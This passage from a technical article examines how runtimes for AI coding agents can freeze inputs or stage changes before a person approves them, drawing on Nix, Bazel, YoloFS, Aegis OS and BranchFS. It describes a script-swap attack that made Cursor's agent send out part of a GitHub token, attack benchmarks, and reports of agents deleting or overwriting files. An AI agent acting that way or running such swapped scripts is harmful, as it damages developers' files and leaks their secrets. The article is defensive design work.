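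Suppose a build turns the website's source into pages and writes the build time at the bottom of each one. Two computers would produce different pages under the same path. An approval that names this path therefore covers the instructions for making the pages, not the pages themselves. The stored pages won't change, but if Nix deletes and rebuilds them, the path will contain different bytes. For the person's approval to cover the result, the runtime also has to record a digest of the content.

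Bazel makes the same distinction. The digest c19d identifies an action's inputs, and a separate table, the *action cache*, records which output files the action produced. Anyone can check an output file against its own digest, but that check can't show that the file came from those inputs.

A jmmv.dev article describes an outage of this kind that involved no attack. When remote execution had trouble, Bazel built a helper program called singlejar on the machine that managed the build, without a sandbox. The result didn't suit the remote workers, but Bazel saved it in the action cache as the usual action's output. Later builds that used it failed until it was removed. The article recommends that only the remote workers be able to write to the action cache, and that the network enforce this, because users can change Bazel's own settings. If a deployment includes compiled pages, the input tree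 freezes them, but whether they match the source that the developer reviewed depends on who could write to the action cache.

### Scripts that an agent downloads twice

So far, every input has come from the developer's machine. A downloaded input comes from a server, which can send something different each time. In *Bypassing Cursor Agents Guardrails through a Script Inspection Design Flaw*, Lavi (2026) tested this on Cursor, a coding agent, by setting up a website for an invented tool. When asked to install the tool, the agent fetched and read the installation script, analysed the program the script referred to, and judged the installation safe.

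It then ran the installation command from the website, which downloads the script again and passes it straight to the shell. This time the server sent a different script, which read secrets from the agent's environment and sent out the first three characters of a GitHub access token to prove that it could. The agent could have run the harmless copy it already had on disk.

Cursor classified the report as out of scope because the user had told the agent to install something from an untrusted site. That is reasonable, since such a site could also hide harmful code in a program that the agent fails to analyse. But the agent's inspection can't protect anyone if the shell runs a different script from the one it inspected. The test also has limits, since it is one demonstration by a company that sells security products, the agent refused some earlier, less convincing versions, and a weaker model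 ran the command without inspecting anything.

To prevent this, a runtime can fetch the script once before it displays the request, put it in the content-addressed store, show the approver that copy, and run it by digest. It also has to run the script without the network, or with access only to named servers, because an installation script usually downloads more files. Lavi's script downloaded a program and checked it against a hash from the same server. Such a check detects a damaged download, but a server that sends a different program can also send a matching hash.

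The expected digest must come from a source other than the download and be known beforehand. Nix has a special type of build for this, which declares the hash of its output in advance. According to *Advanced Attributes* in the Nix manual, such a build may use the network, and Nix compares its output with the declared hash. *Content-addressing derivation outputs*, in the same manual, calls this arrangement "carefully controlled impurity".

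The store path of a download with a declared hash depends only on that hash and the download's name, so moving the file to another web address doesn't trigger a rebuild. But a developer who changes the address to a newer release and forgets to update the hash can get the old release from the store with no error message. Anyone who updates an approved download needs to change the hash and have someone review the new content.

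jmmv.dev argues that even a correct check inside a build step isn't enough. The code for the step may come from someone whose work nobody has reviewed, and that person can leave the check out. The article therefore recommends cutting off the workers' network access entirely. The same reasoning applies to a developer approving a 300-line script, who would have to notice every download that lacks a check.

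But deploy.sh needs a network connection to upload the site, so a team can split it into two actions. The first builds the pages in a hermetic sandbox and puts them in the store. The second takes only the finished pages and the upload program as inputs. It can connect only to the server named in the request, but no digest covers the server's reply.

### Clocks, random numbers, kernels and processors

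A command in a hermetic sandbox still has inputs that aren't files. Bazel's experimental sandbox, for example, deliberately gives each step the Linux devices that produce random numbers. This can interfere with reusing build results. jmmv.dev's *Bazel action determinism* (2025) explains that Bazel relies on steps behaving the same way every time, and that the rare exceptions cause subtle and frustrating failures.

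| Remaining input | Can a runtime fix it? | Is that useful for an approved deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Partly, by giving programs a chosen time | Rarely, because secure connections check the date on certificates |
| Random numbers | Partly, if the program accepts a fixed starting value | No, because passwords and keys must be unpredictable |
| System programs and libraries | Yes, with a container image named by digest | Yes |
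| Kernel | Yes, with a virtual machine | Only if a program depends on it |
| Processor | Partly, because a virtual machine can offer a standard set of features | Rarely |

According to jmmv.dev, timestamps are acceptable in remote execution because they come from the worker, where no outsider can alter them. Approvals can use the same test of whether an outsider can alter the input. A colleague can edit a file but can't change the worker's clock. If deploy.sh behaves differently on Fridays, the line that checks the day is in the text that the developer approved. Freezing the clock would make the run more repeatable but wouldn't keep out any unapproved change.

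System programs are different because someone can update them between approval and execution. According to Bazel's documentation, Bazel doesn't track tools outside the project, so two users with different compilers in `/usr/bin` can wrongly share results. In the Remote Execution API, an action can state requirements for the machine, but the server may choose any worker that meets them, and the client must ensure that every such worker gives the same result. A requirement such as "Linux" still allows workers with different programs, libraries and kernels. Many remote execution services also accept a container image as a requirement, and naming that image by digest fixes its programs and libraries, but not the kernel.

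### What agent runtimes use today

Agent runtimes have adopted methods for hiding inputs much more than methods for freezing them, and their sandboxes mainly restrict what a command can write and which servers it can contact. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, preprint, October 2026) describes the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as working directly in the live project folder.

Codex can also restrict read access, as shown in the *linux-sandbox* code of core-agent-ide, a project that carries a copy of Codex's source. With full read access, the sandbox mounts the whole machine read-only. With restricted access, it starts from an empty filesystem and adds only the listed folders, plus common system folders if the policy includes them. If the operating system can't enforce the restriction, Codex rejects the policy instead of granting more access. The developers kept the existing behaviour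 of broad read access when they introduced the setting.

This comes close to declaring the inputs, but a read-only mount only prevents the sandboxed command from changing the folder. Other programs can still write to it, and the command can read their edits immediately. A runtime could also freeze the inputs by mounting a snapshot instead of the live folder, which would be a small change to this code.

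Zhao's own system, Aegis OS, gives each agent a copy-on-write clone of the project when a session starts, so later edits to the original don't reach the agent's commands. But the agent can still change the clone, so it isn't a frozen copy of what a person approved. Aegis OS also has a content-addressed store, which agents use to pass large files to each other without pasting them into messages. The store is separate from the clone, and Zhao doesn't describe using the store to pin the inputs of an approved command.

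The sandbox's settings also need protection. According to jmmv.dev, Bazel users can change the options that decide where a step runs, often in a file inside the repository. Bazel's invocation policy, a barely documented feature, lets an administrator enforce certain options from outside. An agent runtime needs something similar, because an agent that can edit the project may also be able to edit the sandbox's configuration.

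Declaring every input is much harder for an agent's commands than for build steps. A team writes a build step once and runs it thousands of times, so it's worth an hour to find a missing input. An agent may write a command seconds before running it and never use it again. Often the command's purpose is to find out which files matter, so an agent that searches a project for every use of a function can't list the matching files in advance. Many tools also read settings from the home folder and keep their own caches, and those caches are useless in a fresh sandbox. If each missing file caused a failure and then another approval request, developers would soon turn the sandbox off.

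A runtime can instead declare inputs more coarsely. It can use a snapshot of the whole project as the input root, add a container image named by digest and a short list of environment variables, and hide everything else. Searches then work normally, but the approval window should still show only the authority set.

Most searches and test runs shouldn't need this much preparation, since a late edit usually does little damage and the agent can rerun the command. Deployments, database changes and releases justify it better because they are harder to undo, and a team repeats them often enough to get the list of inputs right, as with a build step.

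## Can a person approve the finished changes instead of the inputs?

All the designs above ask the developer before the command runs, so the runtime has to work out which files the command will read. The runtime could instead run the command first, in an isolated copy of the project, and then ask the developer to approve the resulting changes. *Staging* means holding an action's changes in a separate layer until a person accepts them.

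Suppose the agent wants to run `./tidy`, a compiled program that checks the website's pages for errors. Nobody on the team has its source code. A request before the run can show the command and the program's digest, and neither helps the developer decide. After a staged run, the request can show that the program corrected one page and deleted two others. The steps are:

1. The runtime gives the command a private view of the project. The command can read every file, but its writes go to a separate layer.
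2. The command runs without an approval request and without network access.
3. When it finishes, the runtime ends any processes it left behind and makes the layer read-only.
4. The runtime fills the approval window with the differences between the layer and the working tree.
5. If the developer accepts, the runtime copies exactly those bytes into the working tree. If not, it deletes the layer.

The developer no longer has to list the inputs, which was the hardest part of freezing them. If a colleague edits a page while `./tidy` is running, the result may combine old and new text, but the developer sees that result before it takes effect. The runtime now has to freeze the result instead of the inputs. If it shows the differences before ending the leftover processes, one of them can alter a page that the developer has already read.

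### How YoloFS stages an agent's changes

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that stages everything an agent's commands write. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent act without asking.) YoloFS covers all the files on the machine, not only the project's. Each command runs with YoloFS as its root folder, so it has no path to the originals.

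Suppose the agent runs a script that rewrites `index.html`, deletes `old.html` and renames `news.html` to `archive.html`.

| Operation | What YoloFS records | What the agent sees | The real file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite index.html | index.html leads to staged file 1 | The new text | Still has the old text |
| Delete old.html | old.html leads nowhere | No such file | Still there |
| Rename news.html | archive.html leads to the real news.html | archive.html | Still called news.html |

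YoloFS stores the new text of index.html in a separate folder under the number 1. A table in memory records where each changed path leads, and an append-only log called the *journal* records each change to the table. YoloFS reads files that the agent hasn't changed straight from the live folders, so it doesn't freeze a command's inputs.

After each command, YoloFS adds a marker to the journal and gives the agent a list of the files the command changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier marker. The journal keeps the abandoned changes, so the developer can still examine them.

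At the end of the session, the developer starts a review. A tool replays the journal, works out the net changes and compares each path with the real files. The developer can then commit the changes, discard them or leave them staged. The agent can't commit its own changes, because the kernel rejects any commit request from a process running inside YoloFS. When the developer commits, the tool installs staged file 1 as index.html, deletes old.html and renames news.html.

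The result isn't completely frozen during the review. YoloFS makes a new version of a staged file only when a program opens it for writing after a marker. A background process that already has index.html open can therefore probably keep writing to the version under review, and the design has no step to end the agent's processes first. A renamed file has no staged copy, so if the agent renames news.html to archive.html and a colleague edits news.html after the review, the commit moves the edited text to archive.html.

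### Evidence from misuse reports and tests

Zhong and colleagues based their design on 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports cover 13 agent runtimes, and 205 of the reports are GitHub issues. Of the 290, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a flaw without showing any impact. Among the 207 cases of harm or attack, 44% involved unwanted writes, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. Staging can hold back writes and deletions, but not leaks. In 42% of the cases, the harm reached beyond the project folder, which is a good reason to stage the whole machine's files.

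Failures of user approval before a run also played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had allowed actions without looking at them, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do. These figures cover only what people chose to report, so they don't measure how often agents cause harm in normal use. An AI agent first labeled 190 of the reports, and the researchers then reviewed its labels.

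An earlier draft by Zhong and colleagues compares the undo features of six runtimes. Claude Code's undo feature doesn't cover shell commands. Cursor and Copilot had the same limit, and Codex had no undo feature. The draft attributes 65% of all the damage to shell commands.

To test whether seeing a command's effects helps, the researchers built 11 small projects in which a routine command caused hidden damage. In one, a packaging command deleted the source files. In some projects the agent could read the script, in others a chain of scripts hid the damage, and three used compiled programs without source code. Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight projects. In the other three, it took the damage for normal behaviour. For example, when a deployment script deleted the source folder after copying it, Claude Code mentioned the deletion but accepted it.

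Those three sets of changes stayed staged, so a developer could still have rejected them. But no people took part in the test, and a developer might also have accepted them. Without YoloFS, Claude Code and Copilot each let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects. Codex always asked for permission to run the command outside its sandbox, but it didn't show the hidden effects. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines each, so a deleted file was easy to notice.

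A second test used 112 routine tasks, each a single file operation such as copying or deleting. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and the average number of permission requests per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4. Codex also averaged 0.4 and completed every task. The YoloFS figure counts requests for access to files outside the project but leaves out the final review. With a review after every task, it would be 1.4, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. YoloFS therefore reduces requests only if the user reviews several tasks at once, and a long session can produce too many changes to read. In a timing test of YoloFS on a series of changes to the Linux kernel, the final commit contained more than 100,000 files.

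### Aegis OS asks when the agent commits

Aegis OS uses the same order for several agents working on one project. Each agent can edit its private clone, run programs and exchange messages with the other agents without asking for approval. It requests approval when it tries to commit, which here means copying its changes into the live project. The developer can also grant a *lease*, which approves commits for a set time, such as an hour.

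Zhao counted how often different rules would interrupt a developer, first in 50 scripted tasks and then in records of 52 real coding sessions.

| Rule | Requests in 1,500 scripted tool calls | Requests in 28,087 recorded tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every change | 860 (57.3%) | 14,974 (53.3%) |
| Ask unless a list permits the call | 680 (45.3%) | 8,016 (28.5%) |
| Ask at each commit | 50 (3.3%) | 1,397 (5.0%) |
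| Aegis OS with leases | 1 (0.07%) | 315 (1.1%) |

The last row doesn't support approving finished changes. In the scripted tasks, one approval covered 50 commits, so 49 of them reached the live project without anyone looking at them. Records from five sessions in which agents used Aegis OS on its own code contain 68 commit calls and only 15 approvals.

Asking for approval at each commit is the fairer comparison. It cut the scripted requests from 860 to 50, but each of the 50 covered a whole task. Zhao assumes that a developer answers any request in five seconds, which is too short to read changes to several files. For the recorded sessions, which all come from one engineering organisation, Zhao calculated how often each rule would have triggered a request. The row for commits describes an ordinary clone and sandbox, not Aegis OS.

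Zhao also ran 80 attacks, ten of each of eight kinds, including reading credentials, sending secrets to other servers and planting hooks. All 80 succeeded against an unprotected process, as Zhao had designed them to, and none succeeded against Aegis OS on macOS or Linux. An imitation of the sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex let 68 succeed with network access and 48 without it. Only three kinds tested the commit step, by trying to plant files that run later, apply half of a conflicting commit or overwrite another agent's edit.

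These results show that the parts of Aegis OS work as designed, since switching off any one of them reopened at least part of an attack group. They are weak evidence about other attacks, because Zhao wrote both the system and the benchmark and aimed each group at one of the system's parts. An early Linux run also passed two groups for the wrong reason, because a configuration mistake had hidden every workspace from the sandbox. Zhao fixed and reported the mistake. The protection requires the developer to switch off or intercept the agent's ordinary file and shell tools, which would otherwise bypass Aegis OS.

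The clones save time by leaving out large folders such as `.git`, which holds the project's history, and `node_modules`, which holds installed JavaScript packages. An agent testing the website has to reinstall the packages, so its tests may run on newer versions than those in the live project. Commands that read the project's history won't work normally.

Aegis OS can also miss an edit inside the clone if the agent keeps the file's size the same and restores its old timestamp. The edit then appears in neither the differences nor the commit, so it can't reach the live project. But any tests the agent ran used the edited file, so a good test result may not apply to the changes the developer approves.

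### Simpler forms of staging

*Do, or do not. There is no try* introduces `try`, a Linux command-line tool that uses namespaces and an overlay filesystem to let the user inspect a single command's effects before they reach the live system. It describes the tool as a prototype and warns against using it for commands the user doesn't already trust, because it allows all network calls.

BranchFS is for agents that try several solutions to one problem in parallel. Each attempt gets its own branch of the project. The first branch to commit invalidates all others from the same parent, so they can no longer be committed. Wang and Zheng chose this rule because the other branches started from files that the first commit has changed, and committing them could silently damage the result.

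This avoids conflicts but can waste work. If one agent repairs the upload script while another corrects a spelling mistake on a page, accepting either change discards the other. The rule suits competing attempts much better than separate tasks. BranchFS also has no step where a person decides. In its accompanying library, a program picks the winner, for example the first attempt that succeeds or the one with the highest score. A runtime could add an approval step by freezing the winning branch and showing its changes to a person before the commit.

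### When the live project changes after the review

Suppose that at 13:50 the agent copies the project's deploy.conf and, in the copy, turns on the deletion of old files. This is harmless because the file names the test server. The developer opens the review at 14:00. A colleague then switches the live file to the public server, and the developer accepts the agent's change at 14:01.

| Line | Original | Agent's version | Live file at 14:01 | After a merge |
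|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | server = test | server = test | server = public | server = public |
| 2 | user = deploy | user = deploy | user = deploy | user = deploy |
| 3 | folder = site | folder = site | folder = site | folder = site |
| 4 | compress = yes | compress = yes | compress = yes | compress = yes |
| 5 | delete_old = no | delete_old = yes | delete_old = no | delete_old = yes |

The runtime can refuse the commit because the live file no longer matches the version it used for the review. Nobody loses any work, but the developer has to review the changes again.

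It can overwrite the live file with the agent's version. The file then contains exactly the text the developer accepted, but the colleague's switch to the public server on line 1 disappears without a message. The developer approved only a change to line 5 and never saw the colleague's change.

Or it can do a *three-way merge*, which compares both versions with the original and combines their changes if they affect different lines. The merged file names the public server and deletes old files, a combination that neither the developer nor the colleague approved. The developer probably didn't see line 1, because diff tools usually show only three unchanged lines on either side of a change.

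Merging is still useful. In one of Zhao's tests, three agents edited different functions in the same file. When they wrote to it directly, only the last agent's changes remained, while a merge kept all three agents' changes. But the merge has to happen before the approval, so that the person sees the merged text.

| System | Does it merge? | When does a person decide? | What happens if the live file has changed? |
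|---|---|---|---|
| YoloFS | No | Before the commit | The commit replaces it with the staged version |
| BranchFS | No | Never | A branch can't commit after another branch has won |
| Aegis OS | Yes | Before the merge that writes the files, or not at all under a lease | It merges changes to different lines and refuses the commit if the same lines conflict |

Zhong and colleagues leave conflicts between YoloFS sessions to other systems. The review compares the staged files with the real ones, so the developer would notice if a commit would undo an edit a coworker made before the review. But an edit made after the review would be lost, because the commit installs the staged file without checking the real one again.

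In Aegis OS, the final text of a change may not exist until after a person has approved it. Zhao's introduction describes checking the merge and requesting approval as a single step, but in the more detailed description, Aegis OS applies its approval rules to each call before carrying it out. A commit without a lease produces a request that summarises the action and the changed files. For changes to hooks and build scripts, Zhao explains that the agent calls the commit again after the approval, and ordinary commits appear to work the same way. This second call brings in recent edits from the live project, merges them and writes the result.

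The design also has no digest tying the approval to the contents of the changed files. As described, an agent could get approval for a commit, edit a file in its clone again, and then make the call that the approval lets through. Storing a digest of all the changes with the approval would prevent this, as OpenClaw's digest does for a script.

Aegis OS can run a check on the merged files before it writes them. Zhao tested this with one agent that renamed a function and another that added a call to the old name elsewhere in the file. The edits merged without a conflict but produced a program that wouldn't compile. Running the compiler before writing the file caught the problem in all ten trials. A compiler wouldn't report an error in the merged deploy.conf, because every line in it is valid.

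A safer runtime would merge the agent's staged changes before asking for approval, freeze the merged result and show the developer how it differs from the live files. When the developer accepts, the runtime would refuse to commit if any affected live file had changed since it showed those differences. A refusal loses less work here than when a runtime rechecks a script, because the agent's work is still staged. The runtime can merge again and show the developer only what is new.

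That check leaves the usual gap of a few milliseconds before the write, when the file can still change. Linux can swap two files in one step, which helps close this gap. The runtime swaps the new file with the live one, then checks the file it replaced. If that isn't the version the person reviewed, the runtime swaps them back and asks for approval again.

Checking only the affected files still misses some conflicts. If the agent changes only the upload script and a colleague changes only deploy.conf, the live project can end up with the same kind of mismatch as a torn copy. The runtime could check every file the agent has read, but in a busy project it would refuse many harmless commits.

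### Effects that a runtime can't hold back

A staged run of deploy.sh with network access would put the site online, and the developer would then be left to approve a new line in a log file. Emails, payments and changes to a cloud account have the same problem, because they take effect on someone else's computer before the review starts. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that discarding a BranchFS branch doesn't reverse network traffic, messages between programs or device actions.

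They suggest holding outside actions in a buffer until the commit, but leave this for future work. This can work if the command doesn't need a reply. A runtime can keep an email as a draft, show the developer the exact text and recipients, and send that draft after approval. But a script that creates a cloud server and then installs software on it needs the server's address before it can install anything, so the runtime can't hold back the first request and still run the rest.

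Reading a file can also have permanent effects, since nobody can take back a password once a program has sent it to a stranger. So YoloFS doesn't rely on staging for reads, and by default it asks before a command reads anything in the user's home folder. It pauses the program, shows the developer the path and the kind of access, and denies the access if no answer comes in time. The developer is still approving an action before it happens, but a specific file is easier to judge than a shell command.

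Aegis OS keeps passwords out of the sandbox and sends network traffic through a program that adds a password only to requests for permitted addresses. Those requests take effect immediately, without approval, so an agent working inside its clone can still affect the outside world. For example, an agent that is allowed to write to a project's public issue tracker can post private source code there, a risk that Zhao acknowledges.

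A deployment can combine approval of finished changes with approval of frozen inputs. If a team splits the deployment into a build and an upload, as it might with a hermetic sandbox, the developer can review the finished pages after a staged build and then approve the upload as a frozen action. Commands that only change files can stop after the review.

### Approved files that run later

A change to a file can also have its main effect after the commit. Suppose the agent adds a line to the project's Makefile, which lists the commands for building the site. Accepting the change only alters text, but when the developer next types `make`, the new line runs in the developer's account, outside the sandbox and with full network access. Git hooks, package installation scripts and editor settings can also run code this way.

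Aegis OS has a list of such files, including Git hooks, Makefile, package.json and the workflow files that run on GitHub. It asks a person about any commit that touches one, even under a lease. It did so in all ten attacks of this kind, and when Zhao switched the rule off, all ten files reached the live project. Zhao counted asking a person as a successful defence, so the test doesn't show whether that person would recognise the harmful line.

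The list also depends on file names. It doesn't include deploy.sh, so under a lease an agent could change that script without a request, and the change would take effect at the next deployment. Zhao notes the same gap for ordinary source code that someone later runs outside Aegis OS. Adding more names would help, but almost any file in a software project is eventually an input to some command.

The runtime could keep the digest of every file a person accepts in a review. When the agent later asks to run `make`, the approval window could show only the inputs that don't match an accepted version.

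## How much time and storage does freezing take?

Freezing a project's files takes milliseconds if the copies can share unchanged data, and up to a few seconds if the runtime has to duplicate every byte. Copying running processes can take much longer, but few approvals need it. Storage depends more on how much of the project changes between approvals and how long the runtime keeps each copy than on the project's size.

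### What capture time depends on

Let N be the number of files in the project, B their total size, D the data that programs have written but the system hasn't yet put on disk, and s the speed of the disk.

- Cloning file by file takes time in proportion to N, because the filesystem makes a new entry for each file but copies no contents.
- A full copy takes roughly B / s on top of that. Hashing also grows with B, at the speed of the processor or of reading the files, whichever is slower.
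- A Btrfs subvolume snapshot takes a small fixed time plus about D / s. N makes hardly any difference.

Zhao's tests of Aegis OS fit the rule for clones well. On a Mac, cloning took 0.71 milliseconds for 100 files, 1.85 for 300 and 6.28 for 1,000. That is about six or seven microseconds per file, even though the average file in the largest project was about four times as big as in the smallest.

| Operation | Files | Time | Machine | Source |
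|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone on APFS | 1,000 (78 MB) | 6.3 ms | Apple Silicon Mac | Zhao |
| Clone on Btrfs | 1,000 (78 MB) | 15.6 ms | Linux virtual machine on the same Mac | Zhao |
| Clone on XFS | 1,000 (78 MB) | 32.1 ms | Same virtual machine, very noisy timings | Zhao |
| Full copy on ext4 | 1,000 (78 MB) | 35.1 ms | Same virtual machine | Zhao |
| `git worktree` on Btrfs | 1,000 (78 MB) | 57 ms | Same virtual machine | Zhao |
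| Btrfs snapshot of freshly written files | 1,000 (80 MB) | 27.9 ms | Same virtual machine | Zhao |
| Btrfs snapshot of files already on disk | 10,000 | 2.1 ms | Same virtual machine | Zhao |
| New BranchFS branch | 100 | 0.29 ms | AMD Ryzen 5 processor, SSD | Wang and Zheng |
| New BranchFS branch | 10,000 | 0.31 ms | Same machine | Wang and Zheng |

The clones used less than 1 MB of new disk space, while the ext4 copy and the Git worktree each duplicated all 78 MB.

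The Btrfs snapshot of 1,000 files took 13 times as long as the snapshot of 10,000 files. Zhao had just written the smaller project, so Btrfs first had to move 80 MB from memory to disk. Cloning the same fresh files one at a time was faster because, according to Zhao, it only changes records in memory. Agents often ask to deploy seconds after a build, so this delay will be common. If the build produced 1 GB, writing it to an SSD at the 576 MB per second that Wang and Zheng measured on theirs would take nearly two seconds. The runtime could avoid most of that wait by starting to write pending data to disk as soon as the build ends.

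BranchFS is the fastest in the table, but a new branch is just an empty layer and captures no files.

The time per file also depends on the program that does the cloning. Zhao's first version made 12 to 16 system calls for each file and took 37.4 milliseconds on Btrfs. Reducing that to seven calls cut the time to the 15.6 milliseconds in the table. Linux's `cp` command, which clones by default where it can, took 9.9 milliseconds for the same job, so a runtime on Btrfs hardly needs special code.

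A project of 1,000 files is small, and Zhao's clones leave out the installed packages, which an approved deployment may need. Cloning 50,000 files, including the installed packages, would take about 0.8 seconds at the Btrfs rate and about 0.3 at the APFS rate. That delay is tolerable, but a longer capture gives other programs more time to change files partway through, causing more torn copies and restarts. A subvolume snapshot is better for projects of that size.

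Reading the files takes much longer than cloning them. To find out what an agent had changed, Zhao's runtime at first read every file in the live project, the agent's clone and a saved baseline. This took 542 milliseconds for 1,000 files on Btrfs, about 35 times as long as making the clone. Skipping files whose size and modification time hadn't changed cut the time to 7 milliseconds.

A runtime that freezes a snapshot has to read only the files it displays before the approval request appears. It can hash the rest while the developer reads the request, because the snapshot can't change. A runtime that rechecks the originals can't postpone this work, because it has to compute the first hashes before anyone edits the files.

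### Will the developer notice the delay?

A 35-millisecond delay before an approval window opens is too short to notice. Even if the developer decides in five seconds, as Zhao assumes, the slowest clone or copy of 1,000 files in the table adds less than 1% to the wait. A full copy of a 1 GB project would take almost two seconds at the SSD speed above, which is annoying but still short compared with the time it takes to read a script.

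Automatic approval is a harder case because no human pause hides the delay. In the 52 coding sessions that Zhao collected, agents ran 11,070 shell commands, or about 213 per session. Cloning 1,000 files on Btrfs before each command would add a little over three seconds to a session. At the same rate, cloning 50,000 files would add nearly three minutes. Snapshots of files already on disk would add about half a second. So a runtime needs subvolume snapshots to freeze every automatically approved command in a large project. Without them, it should freeze only the risky commands.

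A runtime can also snapshot the files before it knows whether the agent will ask for approval, after the agent's last command finishes and while the model works out its next step. Wang and Zheng estimate that working out the next step takes 0.1 to 10 seconds. If the snapshot is taken in that time, a request can appear as soon as the model has written it. The snapshot may lack an edit that a colleague made a second ago, but the developer still sees the text that will run. Most of these snapshots would go unused, since most steps don't need approval. Taking them anyway is fine if each takes 2 milliseconds, but rather wasteful if each takes 800 milliseconds.

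### Storage for 200 pending approvals

Suppose a project takes up 1 GB, 200 approvals are waiting, and programs change 5 MB of the project between one approval and the next. If the runtime makes full copies, it needs 200 × 1 GB = 200 GB, on top of the project itself.

With copy-on-write, each snapshot shares everything that hasn't changed. The 200 snapshots keep 200 × 5 MB = 1 GB of old data that the live project has replaced. The live project brings the total to about 2 GB.

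Storing n full copies takes n × B of space, while n snapshots take B + n × m, where m is the amount of data that changes between approvals. It is easy to underestimate m. If an agent deletes and reinstalls 400 MB of packages before each request, the 200 snapshots grow to about 80 GB and lose most of their advantage over full copies.

A content-addressed store takes about as much space as snapshots do for source code, but much more for large files that change a little at a time. If the project has a 500 MB test database and each run changes one row, a store that saves whole files keeps a new 500 MB version for every approval, or 100 GB for 200 approvals. A block-level snapshot keeps only the changed blocks.

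Few developers will have 200 requests waiting. A team is more likely to accumulate 200 copies by keeping those from finished runs, which multiplies storage in the same way. Zhao measured similar savings on a smaller scale. Ten agents that each changed 25 files in a clone of the 78 MB project used 19.5 MB in total, compared with 781 MB for ten full copies.

Other programs can undo the savings. A backup tool that doesn't recognise shared blocks will copy each snapshot in full, so the 2 GB become 200 GB on the backup disk. Defragmenting a Btrfs filesystem can also give files separate copies of blocks they had shared. The runtime's folder of frozen copies should therefore be excluded from such backups and from defragmentation.

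### When does an approval need running processes?

An approved `sh ./deploy.sh` starts a new process, so the runtime can freeze its inputs by capturing files and environment variables. Wang and Zheng observe that agents such as Claude Code mostly save files, not process memory. But some actions depend on what a running program has in memory.

One example is a *notebook*, a document made of pieces of code, called cells, that all run in the same long-lived process, usually Python. Suppose an agent asks to run a cell containing `upload(customers)`. The `customers` table may exist only in that process's memory, and another cell could replace it while the request is awaiting approval. A snapshot of the files would not prevent this. An open shell session has the same problem on a smaller scale, because `rm -r "$OUT"` deletes whichever folder an earlier command assigned to `OUT`.

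The runtime can usually save the shell's current directory, variables and functions, which take up a few kilobytes, and start a fresh shell with them. It would have to copy the notebook's process.

The obvious way to freeze the inputs is to run the notebook in a virtual machine and save the whole machine. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) timed two such systems, E2B and CubeSandbox, on a 96-core server with an SSD, using recorded coding tasks. Saving a machine took 1,072 milliseconds on average with E2B and 840 with CubeSandbox. CubeSandbox spent 84% of that time on the machine's memory, and in both systems files took up at most 11% of the time for any save or restore. Saving the machine before each of the 213 commands in a typical session from Zhao's data would add three to four minutes.

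DeltaBox copies only the agent's own processes and files. It duplicates the process and pauses the duplicate, which at first shares all its memory with the original. The whole checkpoint took 10.83 milliseconds on average, including 8.87 for duplicating the process and 0.07 for switching the file layer. Returning to a checkpoint took 1.86 milliseconds. DeltaBox also saves the process to disk in the background with CRIU, a Linux tool for saving and restarting running programs.

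DeltaBox's fast path suits approvals poorly. The paused duplicate is lost if the machine restarts, so a request that waits over a weekend needs the version on disk, which took 9.29 milliseconds to restore. The fast path also requires the process to have only one thread when it splits. Notebook processes usually have several, so DeltaBox relies on CRIU alone for them.

Planarian also handles files and processes together, and adds a way to undo changes on remote services. In their paper on it, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, combine ZFS snapshots with CRIU checkpoints that contain only the memory changed since the last one. (The lead author of TimeTravelContainer is a different Guo.)

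| System | What it copies | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | A virtual machine | 1,072 ms to save, 425 ms to restore | Dong and colleagues |
| CubeSandbox | A virtual machine | 840 ms to save, 644 ms to restore | Dong and colleagues |
| DeltaBox | An agent's files and processes | 10.83 ms to save, 1.86 ms to restore | Dong and colleagues |
| Planarian | A container's files and processes | Saves 10 times as fast as full checkpoints and adds 1% to 3% to the length of administration tasks | Guo and colleagues |
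| TClone | A running desktop | Up to 4.9 times as fast as cloning a virtual machine, and up to 3.4 times as fast as CRIU | Huang and colleagues |
| TimeTravelContainer | A container with a chip-design program running in it | 1.03 s to clone, down from 86.5 s | Guo and colleagues |

These figures come from different machines and programs, so they can't be used to rank the systems. They suggest that the time and storage needed depend heavily on whether a system copies all of a program's memory or shares it. TimeTravelContainer took 86.5 seconds to save the chip-design program's state to disk and load it into a second copy. Several clones running together also needed 31% to 72% less memory, because they share memory that none of them has changed. TClone writes the memory to disk in the background, so the desktop doesn't have to wait for it.

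Dong and colleagues report that the agent never waits for a DeltaBox checkpoint, because the checkpoint finishes while the model is responding. Planarian can also overlap its checkpoints with the model's work. Freezing for an approval could use that time too, but the system would have to save the process before it's clear whether there will be an action to approve.

Pausing the original process, as TimeTravelContainer can, takes less time and storage than copying it. Nothing in the notebook could change `customers` while the developer decides, but the developer couldn't use the notebook either. That is acceptable for a forty-second decision but not for one that waits until Monday.

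### Slower runs from a frozen copy

The first write to a shared file can take a lot of time and storage, because an overlay copies the whole file first. If the filesystem can share blocks, the overlay makes that copy by cloning the file. Dong and colleagues replayed edits that agents had made to files of 128 to 256 kilobytes. Each edit wrote an average of 174 kilobytes to disk with block sharing and 320.5 kilobytes on ext4. The difference hardly matters for source code. But changing one row of a 2 GB database on ext4 means copying all 2 GB first, which would take about three and a half seconds at Wang and Zheng's SSD speed.

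Programs also read a fresh snapshot more slowly at first, because its files may not be in the page cache yet. Wang and Zheng's machine read a 50 MB file at 8,800 MB per second, which is memory speed. A typical SSD is several times slower, so a script that reads the whole 1 GB project may take a second or so longer.

The layer between the program and the files also adds time. BranchFS runs as an ordinary program outside the kernel, and in Wang and Zheng's tests reads ran at 19% of normal speed, or 82% with a feature that lets reads of unchanged files bypass BranchFS. They consider this fast enough for agents, which spend most of their time waiting for the model.

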